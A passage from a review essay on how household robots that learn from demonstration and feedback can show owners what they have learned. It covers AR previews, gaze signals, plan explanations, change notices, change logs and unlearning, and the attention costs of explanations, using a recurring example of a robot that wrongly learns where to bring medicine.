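*Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups of people who taught a robot arm. One group had augmented reality previews, one had written feedback from a foundation model, one had both and one had neither. Everyone could also replay skills on the real arm. The 48 participants, 12 in each group, had an average age of 26. They had up to 40 minutes to teach the arm to mix potting soil and up to 40 more to teach it to set a table for two.

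Teaching had three steps:

1. The participant listed the skills the robot would need, such as "go to the sand bucket".
2. She demonstrated each skill once by moving the arm by hand.
3. She combined the skills into a recipe for a whole task, such as mixing two scoops of lime with one of sand.

The written feedback began at the first step, when a language model wrote its own list of skills, compared it with the participant's and suggested improvements. One participant listed only "scoop material" and "pour material". The model advised making the movement to the bucket a separate skill from scooping, so that the robot could reuse each one.

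The AR previews came in the second and third steps. Through the headset, participants watched an animated robot perform a single skill or a whole recipe, and they could walk around it, pause it or change its speed. They could also preview one skill on up to four objects at once, each with its own coloured robot. Someone who had taught the arm to scoop sand could check whether the same movement would work on the lime and the manure.

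This view helps with a small version of Ada's problem. Suppose a participant ends her demonstration of "go to the bucket" with the arm five inches above the sand bucket. If she has told the system that the skill concerns the bucket, the robot learns to stop five inches above it, wherever it is. If she hasn't named an object, the robot learns to go to that point in the room. She can't tell the two skills apart by replaying them unless the bucket has moved.

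After the teaching, the researchers ran the recipes on the real robot and counted the steps it completed. They tested the tasks participants had taught it, new tasks in the same layout, and the original tasks with the objects moved.

| Feedback besides replay | All tasks | Original tasks | New tasks | Original tasks, objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR and written | 56% | 66% | 57% | 44% |
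| AR only | 32% | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| Written only | 31% | 46% | 32% | 16% |
| None | 19% | 33% | 18% | 6% |

Overall, the group with both kinds of feedback did significantly better than each of the others. With replay alone, the robots completed a third of the steps in the original layout but only 6% after the objects had moved. A replay in the original layout would not have shown participants that drop.

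The evidence for AR by itself is weaker. The AR-only group scored higher than the replay-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study with 12 people per group can easily miss a moderate effect. This matters because AR was the part that showed people what the robot had learned. The advice on the list of skills came before the robot had learned anything, so it made people better teachers without disclosing a learned plan. One participant's comment suggests how the two may have worked together. The language model's advice to split up actions came without a reason, and the participant then saw the reason in the AR preview.

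The language model also commented on each demonstration, using images of its start and end and a plot of the arm's path. It sometimes misidentified objects, and people who used these comments more did not end up with better robots. Moorman and colleagues therefore left the comments out of their final system. But the group with both kinds of feedback had received the comments, so the experiment did not test the exact system they recommend.

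### Did people predict the robot better?

Participants also predicted how well the robot would do on each task, and the researchers calculated the gap between predicted and actual performance. The gap was significantly smaller with AR and written feedback together than with replay alone, both across all tasks (p = 0.011) and on the new and rearranged ones (p = 0.007). The researchers found no significant effect on the original tasks. Neither AR alone nor written feedback alone made a significant difference.

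The smaller gap is encouraging, but it could have arisen without anyone understanding the robot better. Suppose every participant expected the robot to complete 70% of the steps. The gap would be |0.70 − 0.19| = 0.51 for a robot with the replay group's average score, and |0.70 − 0.56| = 0.14 for one with the average score of the group that had both kinds of feedback. The second gap is smaller only because the robot is better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same trained robot to two groups, one with previews and one without, and asking both what it will do.

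Another problem is how "I don't know" answers were scored. Participants rated four statements, such as that the robot would succeed with their recipe, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and "I don't know" counted as 0. By the published method, someone who answered "I don't know" would therefore get a lower predicted score than someone who was sure the robot would fail. If the robot did fail, the "I don't know" would be treated as a very accurate prediction.

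People who received the combined feedback taught for significantly longer than those who received only AR or only replay, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice. An owner might accept the longer teaching time for a skill she will use every day, but probably not for a task she needs done once.

People who used the AR previews more tended to trust the robot more, while those who replayed skills more on the real robot tended to trust it less and report a higher workload. This doesn't show that replay is worse. In the group with replay alone, robots completed less than a fifth of the steps, so low trust was justified. People may also have replayed skills more often because something was going wrong.

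The AR previews left out some of what could go wrong. When animating a whole task, the software assumed that the robot had gripped each object it reached for, so the preview would show a fork arriving safely even if it would slip from the real gripper. One participant in the AR group preferred replay on the real robot because an image that was a centimetre off could hide a failure. Of two participants who had both kinds of feedback, one found real replay too slow for repeated checks, and the other saw no need for it except as a final run once the AR version looked right. Checking in AR first also makes sense in a home, because early attempts are the most likely to break something.

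### Signals on a screen, in a headset and on the wrist

Replay and AR rehearsal come after a demonstration, when the person may already have taught the wrong thing. Habibian and colleagues tested signals that arrive earlier, in an experiment that accompanies their review. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a simple chair. The arm started with an incomplete idea of the task, and participants took hold of it to correct its movements. Each person tried three versions:

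- The robot gave no signals beyond its own movement.
- A computer screen showed the points the robot had learned to reach, in green where it was confident and in red where it was unsure.
- An AR headset showed the same points in the room, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the participant's wrist when the robot approached a point where it was unsure.

To detect uncertainty, the researchers trained several copies of the robot's neural network, each with different random starting weights. The system treated the robot as unsure in a situation when the spread of the actions the copies proposed was greater than 0.45.

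When participants saw only the robot's movement, they were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg it was working on. One participant mistakenly moved the arm to the leg on the far right when it was reaching for the one on the far left. With either kind of added signal, nobody misread which leg the robot was working on, and the robot learned to place the legs more accurately. It was most accurate with the headset and wristband.

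Participants nevertheless liked the screen best. Some said it forced them to look away from the robot, but several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable. Nobody used the wristband without the headset, so the experiment can't isolate the wristband's contribution. Habibian and colleagues suggest that touch and sound suit simple signals, such as an alert that the robot is unsure, and that screens can carry more detail. A wrist alert can reach an owner while she is looking at something else, but she would then have to look at the robot or a screen to find out what the problem was.

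These results concern what the robot was trying to do at that moment, and participants did not have to predict what it would do with a different chair or on another day. The alert also depends on disagreement among the copies, and copies that learned from the same examples can all make the same mistake. If they had all learned to take the tray to the sofa because Ada spent two weeks there, the wristband would stay slack while the robot carried her tablets to her grandson.

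### A glance at the expected answer

A robot can also show what it has learned by moving its head. In an early study, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot learned from a person's examples to sort objects into three bins. Whenever the person picked up an object, the robot looked at the bin where it expected the object to go, so the person could see a wrong expectation at once, without stopping to test the robot.

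The robot calculates its expectation from its belief b(θ) in each possible sorting rule θ:

P(bin | object) = Σ P(bin | object, θ) · b(θ), summed over all rules θ.

The robot turns its head to look at the most probable bin, at a speed proportional to that bin's probability. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to the rule "use the nearest bin" and 20% to "use the bin of the same shape". If an object is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3, the robot turns towards bin 1 at 80% of its top speed.

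The researchers first tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner that moved towards its chosen bin and announced its guess. They compared how well people thought the learner understood each sorting rule with how well it actually understood it, and recorded whether people overestimated or underestimated the learner.

The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner. One version started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. When people could see its guesses, they gave it more examples of the rule it was getting wrong, and it learned better. Another version had no information about shape, so it could never learn the rule based on shape. When people could see this version's guesses, they gave it more examples before stopping and its final performance was worse, but they had a more accurate picture of what it had learned. Ada would be in a similar position if her robot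 sensed the sofa only through a pressure pad. She might waste several evenings on corrections, but the robot's wrong guesses would eventually give her reason to suspect that it couldn't tell who was sitting there.

Gaze was harder to interpret. Seventeen students taught a real PR2 robot with a movable head, and the researchers deliberately didn't explain what its glances meant. Only nine students realised that the glances were connected to the rule the robot had learned. Others thought it was watching where the object had come from, or interpreted its glance at the bin in front as a nod of understanding. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed that were meant to signal the robot's confidence.

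The nine participants who understood the robot's gaze taught it better with gaze than without, and judged more accurately how well it had learned one of the two rules. The other eight did not improve. Everyone had first taught the robot without gaze, so practice could explain some of the gain, but practice should have helped the other eight too. The groups were small, so Huang and colleagues are right to treat the results as trends.

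The misunderstanding about nodding is a particular problem for disclosure because a person who sees a nod will think the lesson has succeeded. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by explaining the gaze when the owner first sets up the robot. Even a well-understood glance, like any preview, concerns only the present situation. But it comes before the robot moves, so if the robot looked at the sofa while Ada was in the kitchen, she could already rule out "go to Ada".

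### What the arm can do and what it has learned

Some signals describe the robot's body rather than what it is learning. A person guiding an arm by hand can easily push a joint to the end of its range or bend the arm into a position from which it can hardly move. The robot may then be unable to repeat the demonstration, even though the person has shown the task correctly.

Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, displayed these limits in AR. They first asked nine robotics and AR developers for ideas. The developers favoured familiar colours, with green for safe and red for unsafe, and suggested attaching the signals to the joints. Some proposed showing only the joint the person was moving, to avoid clutter.

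The researchers then had 36 people teach a robot arm to insert a block and later to pour a drink. One group got feedback while guiding the arm, one got it only after a round of demonstrations, and one got both. Feedback during the demonstration made teaching faster and less mentally demanding, and helped people stay within the arm's limits. Nobody got feedback on the pouring task, but the people who had earlier received it while guiding the arm kept their advantage. They seem to have learned something about the arm that they could use without the headset, at least for the rest of the session.

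Bilal and colleagues designed their signals to show physical limits, so an owner shouldn't mistake them for a report on what the robot has learned. A green joint means that the arm can bend that way, and it stays green even if the robot has learned to put the cup in the wrong place. *X-OOHRI* (2026) similarly marks what a robot can and cannot do. Ada could tell from such marks that her robot is able to carry a tray to the bedroom, but not whether it will take her medicine there at eight.

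Knowing the robot's limits can still help her interpret what she sees. If the robot stops short of a high shelf, she may think it has learned the wrong shelf and teach it again. A mark showing that the shelf is out of reach would prevent this.

### A virtual kitchen that people could revisit

Belardinelli and colleagues combined several of these channels in a virtual kitchen set up in an office lobby. During a demonstration, labels identified the objects the person looked at and the actions the system recognised, so they could see immediately if the system had mistaken one action for another. Afterwards, on request, a translucent copy of the robot moved to the person's side of the table and acted out a plan, announcing each step. The robot's speech also appeared as text, so the study doesn't show how useful sound is by itself.

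Twenty of the 33 participants made a total of 84 requests for plans. The robot acted out a complete plan in less than a quarter of cases. Most often, it found no plan because it had not generalised its lessons far enough. In about one case in eight, it found a plan but couldn't complete it, for instance because a movement that worked with one appliance did not transfer to another.

A failed preview can be as informative as a successful one. People made 19 requests for things they had neither demonstrated nor answered a question about, presumably because they thought the robot had worked them out from other lessons. The robot found a plan for only six, and its failure on the other 13 was a sign that it had learned less than people assumed. But it did not explain its failures well. One participant asked for explanations, and another complained of teaching it things several times and then being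 told it had learned nothing.

People may make little use of such a system when nobody schedules their visits. Participants in this study could return whenever they liked over about 13 weeks. Sixteen came back for a second session, and only two had three or more. Ratings of engagement, understanding and trust did not change significantly between the first and second sessions. As Belardinelli and colleagues point out, the robot and the food were virtual, so teaching brought participants no practical benefit. People might return more often to a physical robot that prepared real food for them.

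### Short sessions and life with a robot

Laboratory sessions are good for comparing channels because researchers can keep the robot and task the same and change only the feedback. These sessions can also show whether newcomers understand a signal. If half of a group of students misread a robot's glance in a session of under 20 minutes, some new owners will probably misread it too.

It is much harder to say how those owners would read the robot's glance after six months. With practice, they might find it as easy to interpret as a family member's, in which case the gaze study underestimates its value. People who wore an AR headset for an experiment may not use one at home, in which case the laboratory results overestimate its value. A single session also cannot show whether an owner will remember a preview months later, or whether the robot will still behave as it did when she watched it.

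The participants also differ from many likely owners. Their average age was about 25 in the chair experiment and *Teaching the Teacher*, and most of those in the virtual kitchen were comfortable with technology. In *Teaching the Teacher*, people with less experience of robots and those with more negative attitudes towards them used the AR previews less. If this holds in homes, the owners who most need help understanding a robot could be the least likely to use the previews.

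The three-visit study with care providers should address some of these problems. Moorman and colleagues announced its design in August 2026, without results. On the second and third visits, participants will have replay, AR previews and written feedback, but no live advice from a robotics expert. On the third visit, they will also choose their own tasks, which is closer to what an owner does than following a researcher's list.

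Visiting a university's model home three times is very different from living with a robot, and the participants will know that they are teaching. Ada didn't know that she was teaching her robot its evening routine by sitting in her usual place, so she had no reason to ask for a preview.

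## Telling the owner that a plan has changed

Ada would not have needed to ask for a preview if the robot had told her about its new plan before carrying it out. In a useful notice, the robot tells the owner what has changed and why, and asks whether she agrees. Ada's robot might say, "From tonight, I will bring the tray at eight to whoever is on the sofa, because you were on the sofa every time you called. Is that right?" She would probably think of her grandson and say no.

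If π_old is yesterday's policy and π_new is today's, the change is the set of situations in which they differ, {s : π_old(s) ≠ π_new(s)}. This set is usually much smaller than everything the robot has learned, so it takes less time to read about. But a description of the change helps only an owner who understood yesterday's policy. If Ada wrongly believed that the robot recognised her, the notice "I will now come at half past seven" would not correct that belief.

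### The smallest explanation that makes a plan look right

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose a method for deciding what to tell a person about a surprising plan. The robot has a model of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. It also has an estimate of the person's model. If the robot's plan is not the best one according to the person's model, the robot looks for the fewest corrections to that model that would make the plan the best.

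Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, let π* be the robot's plan, and let M_H + E be the person's model after a set of corrections E. The robot wants the smallest E for which

C(π*, M_H + E) = min C(π, M_H + E), taken over all plans π.

Suppose Ada's robot used to carry the tray through the dining room, but tonight it goes through the hall. She thinks the dining room takes one minute and the hall takes two. The robot has learned three things that she doesn't have in mind, and each adds two minutes to a route:

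- Rug: it drives slowly over the dining-room rug, because she once told it to.
- Door: the dining-room door is usually shut at eight, and the robot has to open it.
- Cat: the cat usually sleeps in the hall, and the robot has to edge around it.

| What Ada knows about | Dining room | Hall | Does the hall look right to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No |
| The rug or the door | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
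| The cat | 1 minute | 4 minutes | No |
| The cat, and either the rug or the door | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| The rug and the door | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| All three | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |

The robot needs to mention either the rug or the door, not both. The method treats the two explanations as equally good, but Ada may prefer one. If the robot mentions the door, she can leave it open. If it mentions the rug, she may remember that she asked it to slow down only because the floor was wet that day. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

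The shortest explanation can also fail when the person learns more. If Ada knows about the rug and then finds the cat in the hall, the robot's route looks wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that still holds if the person later learns any of the remaining differences. For Ada, it would consist of the rug and the door.

Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives. Telling a person that the robot has to tuck in its arm is enough to explain that action. But if she later hears that it must also lower its body, she will expect a separate action for that, unless she knows that tucking in the arm also lowers the body.

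In tests on standard planning puzzles, the shortest explanation included two or three of the ten differences between the robot's model and the human's in a block-stacking problem, but at least four of five in most of the logistics problems. The search can be slow because any combination of differences could be the explanation, and there are 8 combinations of three differences but 1,024 of ten. On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. No people took part. Chakraborti and colleagues made the human model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's, and assumed that the robot knew this model exactly, whereas a robot in a home would have to guess what its owner believes.

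The more serious limitation for disclosure is that the method explains only plans that look wrong. On an ordinary evening, the robot comes to the sofa as Ada expects, so it has nothing to explain. To reveal which lesson it has learned, the robot would have to run the comparison on evenings that haven't happened yet, such as one with her grandson on the sofa.

### Explaining a change by the feedback behind it

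Sometimes a robot changes because of how its owner reacted to it, and then she needs to know which reactions it responded to. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, describe a simulated vehicle that estimates from interruptions whether its operator's trust is rising or falling:

trust = Σ wᵢ · intᵢ.

Here intᵢ is 1 if the operator let the vehicle finish command i and −1 if the operator interrupted it. The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, allows some interruptions to count more than others. If the total reaches 5, the vehicle keeps its current behaviour. If it falls to −5, the vehicle changes its speed or the distance it keeps from obstacles. When every weight is 1, five interruptions in a row are enough to cause this change.

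The researchers ran 500 trials with each of three simulated operators. The vehicle never settled on a speed below 3.5 metres per second with the operator that prioritised speed, or on a distance below 0.4 metres with the one that prioritised safety.

This vehicle could not have explained its changes very well, because it could not tell from an interruption what the operator disliked. It tried an untested setting close to the one that had lasted longest. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, the same three researchers then had the robot store each successful adaptation as a case and use these cases to guide later ones. In *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation*, Floyd and Aha (2016) added explanations based on explicit feedback from the operator. A household robot built this way might say, "I now carry the tray more slowly because you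 told me I was going too fast."

Floyd and Aha (2017) extended this work in *AI Communications*. Their robot takes its explanations from the cases it already has, so it needs no additional knowledge. In simulation, the explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of the robot's behaviour. This suggests that the robot can correctly identify the operator's complaint, but not that a person who hears the explanation can predict what the robot will do next.

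Such explanations could still be very useful in a home, where interruptions are easy to misread. Floyd and colleagues assumed that operators rarely interrupt because their own goals have changed. But Ada might stop the robot because the phone rang. If it told her only that it would now drive more slowly, she might accept this as an improvement. If it added "because you stopped me five times this week", she could tell it that she had stopped it to answer the phone.

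### Language models and owners who disagree

Language models make it possible to explain a plan without first estimating everything the owner believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the arm can't do something, the user asks why in her own words. A language model picks out the object and action she mentioned and checks the robot's records in a fixed order:

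1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible now?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action missing?

The check that reveals the problem also provides the explanation. For example, the robot may report that it can't open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. If the user answers, "But the drawer is actually closed!", the robot overwrites its record. It accepts such corrections without checking them, so a mistaken user could also give it a false belief.

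Besch and colleagues limit these corrections to facts about the present scene, because teaching new skills or kinds of objects often requires an expert. Ada could use such a system to tell the robot that a drawer is closed, but probably not to change its evening routine. She would also have to notice a problem before she asked.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the robot should also start a conversation when a person does something it did not expect. If Ada were in the kitchen at eight, her robot could ask where she wanted the tray. The proposal covers only cases in which both sides have correct but incomplete information, so it does not address wrong lessons the robot has learned. The paper outlines a user study but reports no results.

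The obvious comparison for a changed plan is what the robot did before. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extended a system that lets agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans answer "why did you do X?" so that they could also answer "why did you do X instead of F?" In a computational test, the contrastive explanations were significantly shorter. Ada's robot could treat yesterday's route as F and explain only why it no longer takes that route.

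If the owner disagrees with the new plan, the robot has to change it again, and it may get that change wrong too. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) reports a test in which people asked a language model to revise a robot's cleaning plan. Everyone ended up with a plan that worked, after an average of 2.4 attempts. But in 4 of 24 requests, the model made only some of the requested changes or added others. The robot should show the owner the revised plan before using it, because the owner couldn't detect either kind of mistake if the robot only said "Done".

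These methods need a robot that stores its knowledge as a model made of explicit facts, conditions and actions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, notes that experts usually write the link between such a model and the robot's software by hand for each type of robot. If a policy is stored in network weights instead, the manufacturer could run the old and new versions on the same simulated evenings and report where their behavior differs.

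### Four times to tell the owner

The robot can tell its owner, Ada, about a new lesson before adopting it, just before first using it, when she asks, or in a periodic summary. Each option would let her catch different mistakes.

| When | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | A wrong lesson before it affects anyone, or a temporary exception that the robot took for a habit | Problems in situations the owner doesn't think of while reading |
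| Just before first use | A mistake that is obvious from who is in the room and what the robot is carrying | Problems that arise only on a later occasion, or any problem if the owner is out of earshot |
| On request | Whatever the owner already suspects | Changes she hasn't noticed |
| In a periodic summary | Gradual drift, and changes she missed or forgot | Anything that goes wrong before the summary arrives |

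A notice before the robot first uses a new rule can fail to reveal a problem with the rule. If Ada is on the sofa that first time, "I am bringing the tray to the person on the sofa" will sound fine. The robot should repeat the notice the first time it brings the tray to someone else under the rule, which it can do only if it can tell people apart.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer robots to explain themselves without being asked. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared two ways for a robot to explain failures. People rated the proactive system's explanations as more timely and easier to understand, and they trusted the robot more. These results may not apply to a robot that has learned the wrong lesson, because it may act on that lesson without any failure to explain.

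Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, finds that people most need explanations at the start of an interaction and when something unexpected happens. A robot could follow this for ordinary changes, but the change to Ada's routine would seem unremarkable until her grandson got the tablets. Walker warns that a robot is also a hazard if it distracts people with badly timed alerts, so it should not tell Ada about the cup cupboard while she is carrying a hot pan.

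We lack direct evidence on whether owners read notices about what a home robot has learned. The closest evidence is the Nest study, in which most owners came to pay less attention to a schedule they could check at any time. This suggests that owners may also ignore periodic summaries. They may be more likely to read a message about a change, but they could tire of repeated notices. A robot should therefore not treat an unread notice as consent to anything that could hurt someone.

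A pressure-pad robot cannot tell that the sofa rule is dangerous. The manufacturer could therefore decide in advance that any lesson about medicine, outside doors or heat needs the owner's approval.

### Approval, change logs and undo

To ask for approval of a new lesson, the robot has to keep it separate from the lessons it already acts on. This is simple for rules, and teachMe's final button already works this way for rules the user enters herself. With a neural network, the manufacturer could train a copy, show the owner how the copy's behaviour differs, and replace the old network only if she agrees. The differences she sees will depend on which situations the manufacturer tests.

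A change log should record each lesson, when the robot learned it, which events led to it and what it replaced. *RoboDoctor* (2026) describes a system that comes close. It leaves the network's weights fixed and keeps lessons in a separate document, where each lesson links the reason for a decision to the method the robot tried and its effect. The system gives each accepted update a new version number and saves a copy. It could also require the owner's approval before accepting an update. *RoboDoctor* acknowledges that revisions are not guaranteed to improve the robot's performance, so earlier versions are worth keeping.

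Undoing a lesson is easy if it is stored as a rule or an entry in a document, because the robot can delete it. Removing one lesson from trained weights is much harder, since each round of training adjusts many of the same weights. The simplest solution is to restore a copy of the weights saved before the lesson. But if Ada discovers in May that the robot learned something wrong in March, restoring that copy would also erase everything useful the robot has learned since.

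Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested more selective methods in simulation. Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot that carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. The researchers tried to remove everything one user had taught the robot. They reran the whole history without that user to see what the result should be. Such a rerun is impossible in a home, because the other users would have to repeat weeks of corrections.

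Pathak and Krishna's log stored who made each correction and when, what the robot had been about to do, the settings for each round of training, and a copy of the network from before each round. When users had corrected the robot by taking full control, the log was enough to remove an unwanted user's influence. Pathak and Krishna went back to the copy from before that user's first session and repeated all the other users' sessions in their original order. The result was as close to the correct robot as random variation in training allowed. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one go was less accurate, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions.

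It was different when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action was then a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) · robot's action + α · user's preferred action.

If α is 0.3, 70% of each correction is what the robot was going to do anyway. Suppose Ada has taught her robot to head for the sofa, and a visiting carer then nudges it to one side on the way. The carer's correction still contains most of the movement towards the sofa, so deleting Ada's corrections doesn't fully remove her lesson. With α at 0.3, repeating the sessions in order left 23% of the removed user's influence beyond what training noise would explain, and retraining in one go left 25%. None of the tested methods recovered the correct robot.

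An owner might instead hope that the robot will forget a bad habit as others correct it. In one test, a habit that all the remaining users opposed shrank to 15% of its original strength and stayed there because the robot kept training on the old corrections. When the researchers also deleted those corrections, the habit shrank to 2%.

The log was also less useful for explaining where a behaviour came from. When one of three users was clearly harmful, it identified that user in 85–95% of runs. But with six users whose preferences varied at random, it ranked their influence no better than a count of their corrections did. If a robot with this kind of log told Ada that her carer had taught it a behaviour, she should treat that as a guess.

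Manufacturers could make lessons easier to undo by keeping them in separate modules. Pathak and Krishna describe a method that leaves the original network fixed and gives each user a small add-on network, which the operator can delete if that user leaves. But Ada's add-on would contain everything she had taught the robot. To remove only the tray lesson, she would need a separate module for it, and the manufacturer would have to decide in advance where one lesson ends and the next begins.

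A robot may return to a behavior even after its owner has successfully undone it. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) describes simulated households in which a language model revises a robot's written notes every night. For ten days, one resident is ill at home, and a glass is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. One version of the robot uses both the notes and a history of where it has seen the object to choose where to look. An owner of such a robot could delete the note about the nightstand, and the robot could still look there first because of the history.

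Ada would have a similar problem with her tray. If she deleted the sofa rule but still sat there at eight, the robot would keep collecting the same evidence and could relearn the rule within two weeks. To avoid this, it would have to remember exactly which rule she had rejected. If it recorded only that she didn't want the tray at eight, she would stop getting her tablets.

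## The costs of showing more

Rule lists, previews, notices and change logs each give owners one more thing to look at. Reading them takes attention, and people tire of it, so an owner who sees more may not understand more. A clear account of a rule can also leave an owner less alert to its mistakes, and someone who is busy understanding a robot may neglect to teach it. A record of what a robot has learned in a home also reveals information about the people who live there.

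### Attention and fatigue

Reading about what a robot has learned may take little time. If a robot learns three things a day and its owner spends 20 seconds reading about each, that takes her a minute a day, or about six hours a year. Whether she keeps reading probably depends more on whether she finds it worthwhile than on how long it takes. The most useful evidence on this comes from music recommendation software rather than robots.

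Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio station that adapted to their ratings and to instructions about which kinds of music to prefer or avoid. Everyone got a 15-minute introduction to the controls, and about half got another 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it decided that two artists were similar. Everyone then used the station as they liked for five days.

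To measure understanding, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions about how to get the station to do something, and weighted each answer by the person's confidence:

score = Σ correctnessᵢ × confidenceᵢ.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4, so scores range from −24 to 24. A confident wrong answer scores lower than a wrong guess. This scoring would also suit tests of home robots, because an owner who is confidently wrong is less likely to check.

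The people who got the extra explanation scored significantly higher on both the first and fifth days, and they reported no greater workload. Five days of use did not significantly improve either group's score. The explanation did not clearly make people happier with the music. Those whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station was worth the effort, but the link was weak.

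A researcher gave these explanations in person, whereas a robot's owner would more likely get a video. The explanations covered how the program learned in general, not what it had learned about each listener, so an owner needs to hear them only once. If Ada knew from the first day that her robot sensed the sofa only through a pressure pad, she could read every later lesson about the sofa with that in mind.

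In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how much an explanation should contain. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthful each part is) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). "I have learned to bring the tray at eight" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out where the tray goes. "At eight I bring the tray to Ada, and if she isn't on the sofa I stay where I am" covers every evening, but it is unsound if the robot can't recognise her.

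Seventeen people listened to songs that a program had chosen for them and read printed explanations of the choices, which varied in soundness and completeness. The researchers expected a medium amount of both to work best, but most people who got those explanations scored near the bottom on understanding. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were the most sound and the most complete. Each group had only four or five people, so the results give some reason to doubt that short explanations are always best, but they don't support much beyond that.

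With the fullest explanations, people risked concentrating on one complicated page and ignoring the others. One group given simplified explanations read that the program had picked a song because of a single feature, such as loudness, when it had used many, and the three lowest trust ratings came from this group. Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless suggest that if users don't think full explanations are worth reading, designers should give up some soundness and keep completeness. That may be good advice for a music program, but it is bad advice for a robot that carries medicine, because Ada would act on the false part of an explanation.

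Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. Ada could make the same mistake about her robot's ability to recognise her, even with the right page in front of her. This is another reason for the app to state that limit plainly instead of leaving her to infer it from a list of sensors.

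### False confidence

An owner who understands a rule may still fail to notice when it gives a bad result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people and a program that predicted the prices of New York apartments. This study also used software rather than a robot, and the program did not learn from its users.

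Some participants saw the program's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose the formulas so that their predictions matched for nearly every apartment. Differences in behavior therefore came from what people could see of the program, not from how accurate its predictions were.

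The preprint, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), describes the first two experiments in detail. Participants guessed what the program would predict (g), saw its prediction (m) and then gave their own estimate of the price (p). |m − g| shows how well participants could predict the program, and |m − p| shows how far their own estimates were from its prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the program's estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only predictions from the eight-feature version. To test whether people could catch a mistake, the experiment included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula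 departed less from this inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

The two experiments show that people who could see the formula were worse at overriding it. "False confidence" is a loose name for this. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature program than in the hidden eight-feature one, but the second experiment did not confirm the difference.

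This effect did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the program's. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the detail on the screen had kept people from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms.

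Ada could be in the same position with the rule "take the tray to whoever sits on the sofa". She could read it and use it to predict what the robot will do, and still not think of her grandson. It might help if, before showing her the rule, the robot asked where the tray should go when she has visitors. It could also point out unusual evenings, but it would have to identify them from its sensors, whereas the researchers in the experiment already knew which apartments were unusual. A pressure pad that measured weight could at least detect that the person on the sofa was much lighter than usual.

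People can also become falsely confident when they are shown nothing. In the 2012 radio study, people who had learned only the controls became more confident that they understood the program, although they understood it no better. Their self-rated confidence rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the fifth, when it was about the same as that of people who had learned how the program worked.

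### What people make of a robot's success rate

A newer study asks what people do with information about how well a robot performs. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. The participants judged whether they would want a robot to do 16 household tasks, such as putting a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door. Before each task, they saw between none and all of these items:

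- the robot's own estimate of how often it would succeed
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed at a similar task

They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, which the researchers drew at random according to the robot's real success rate.

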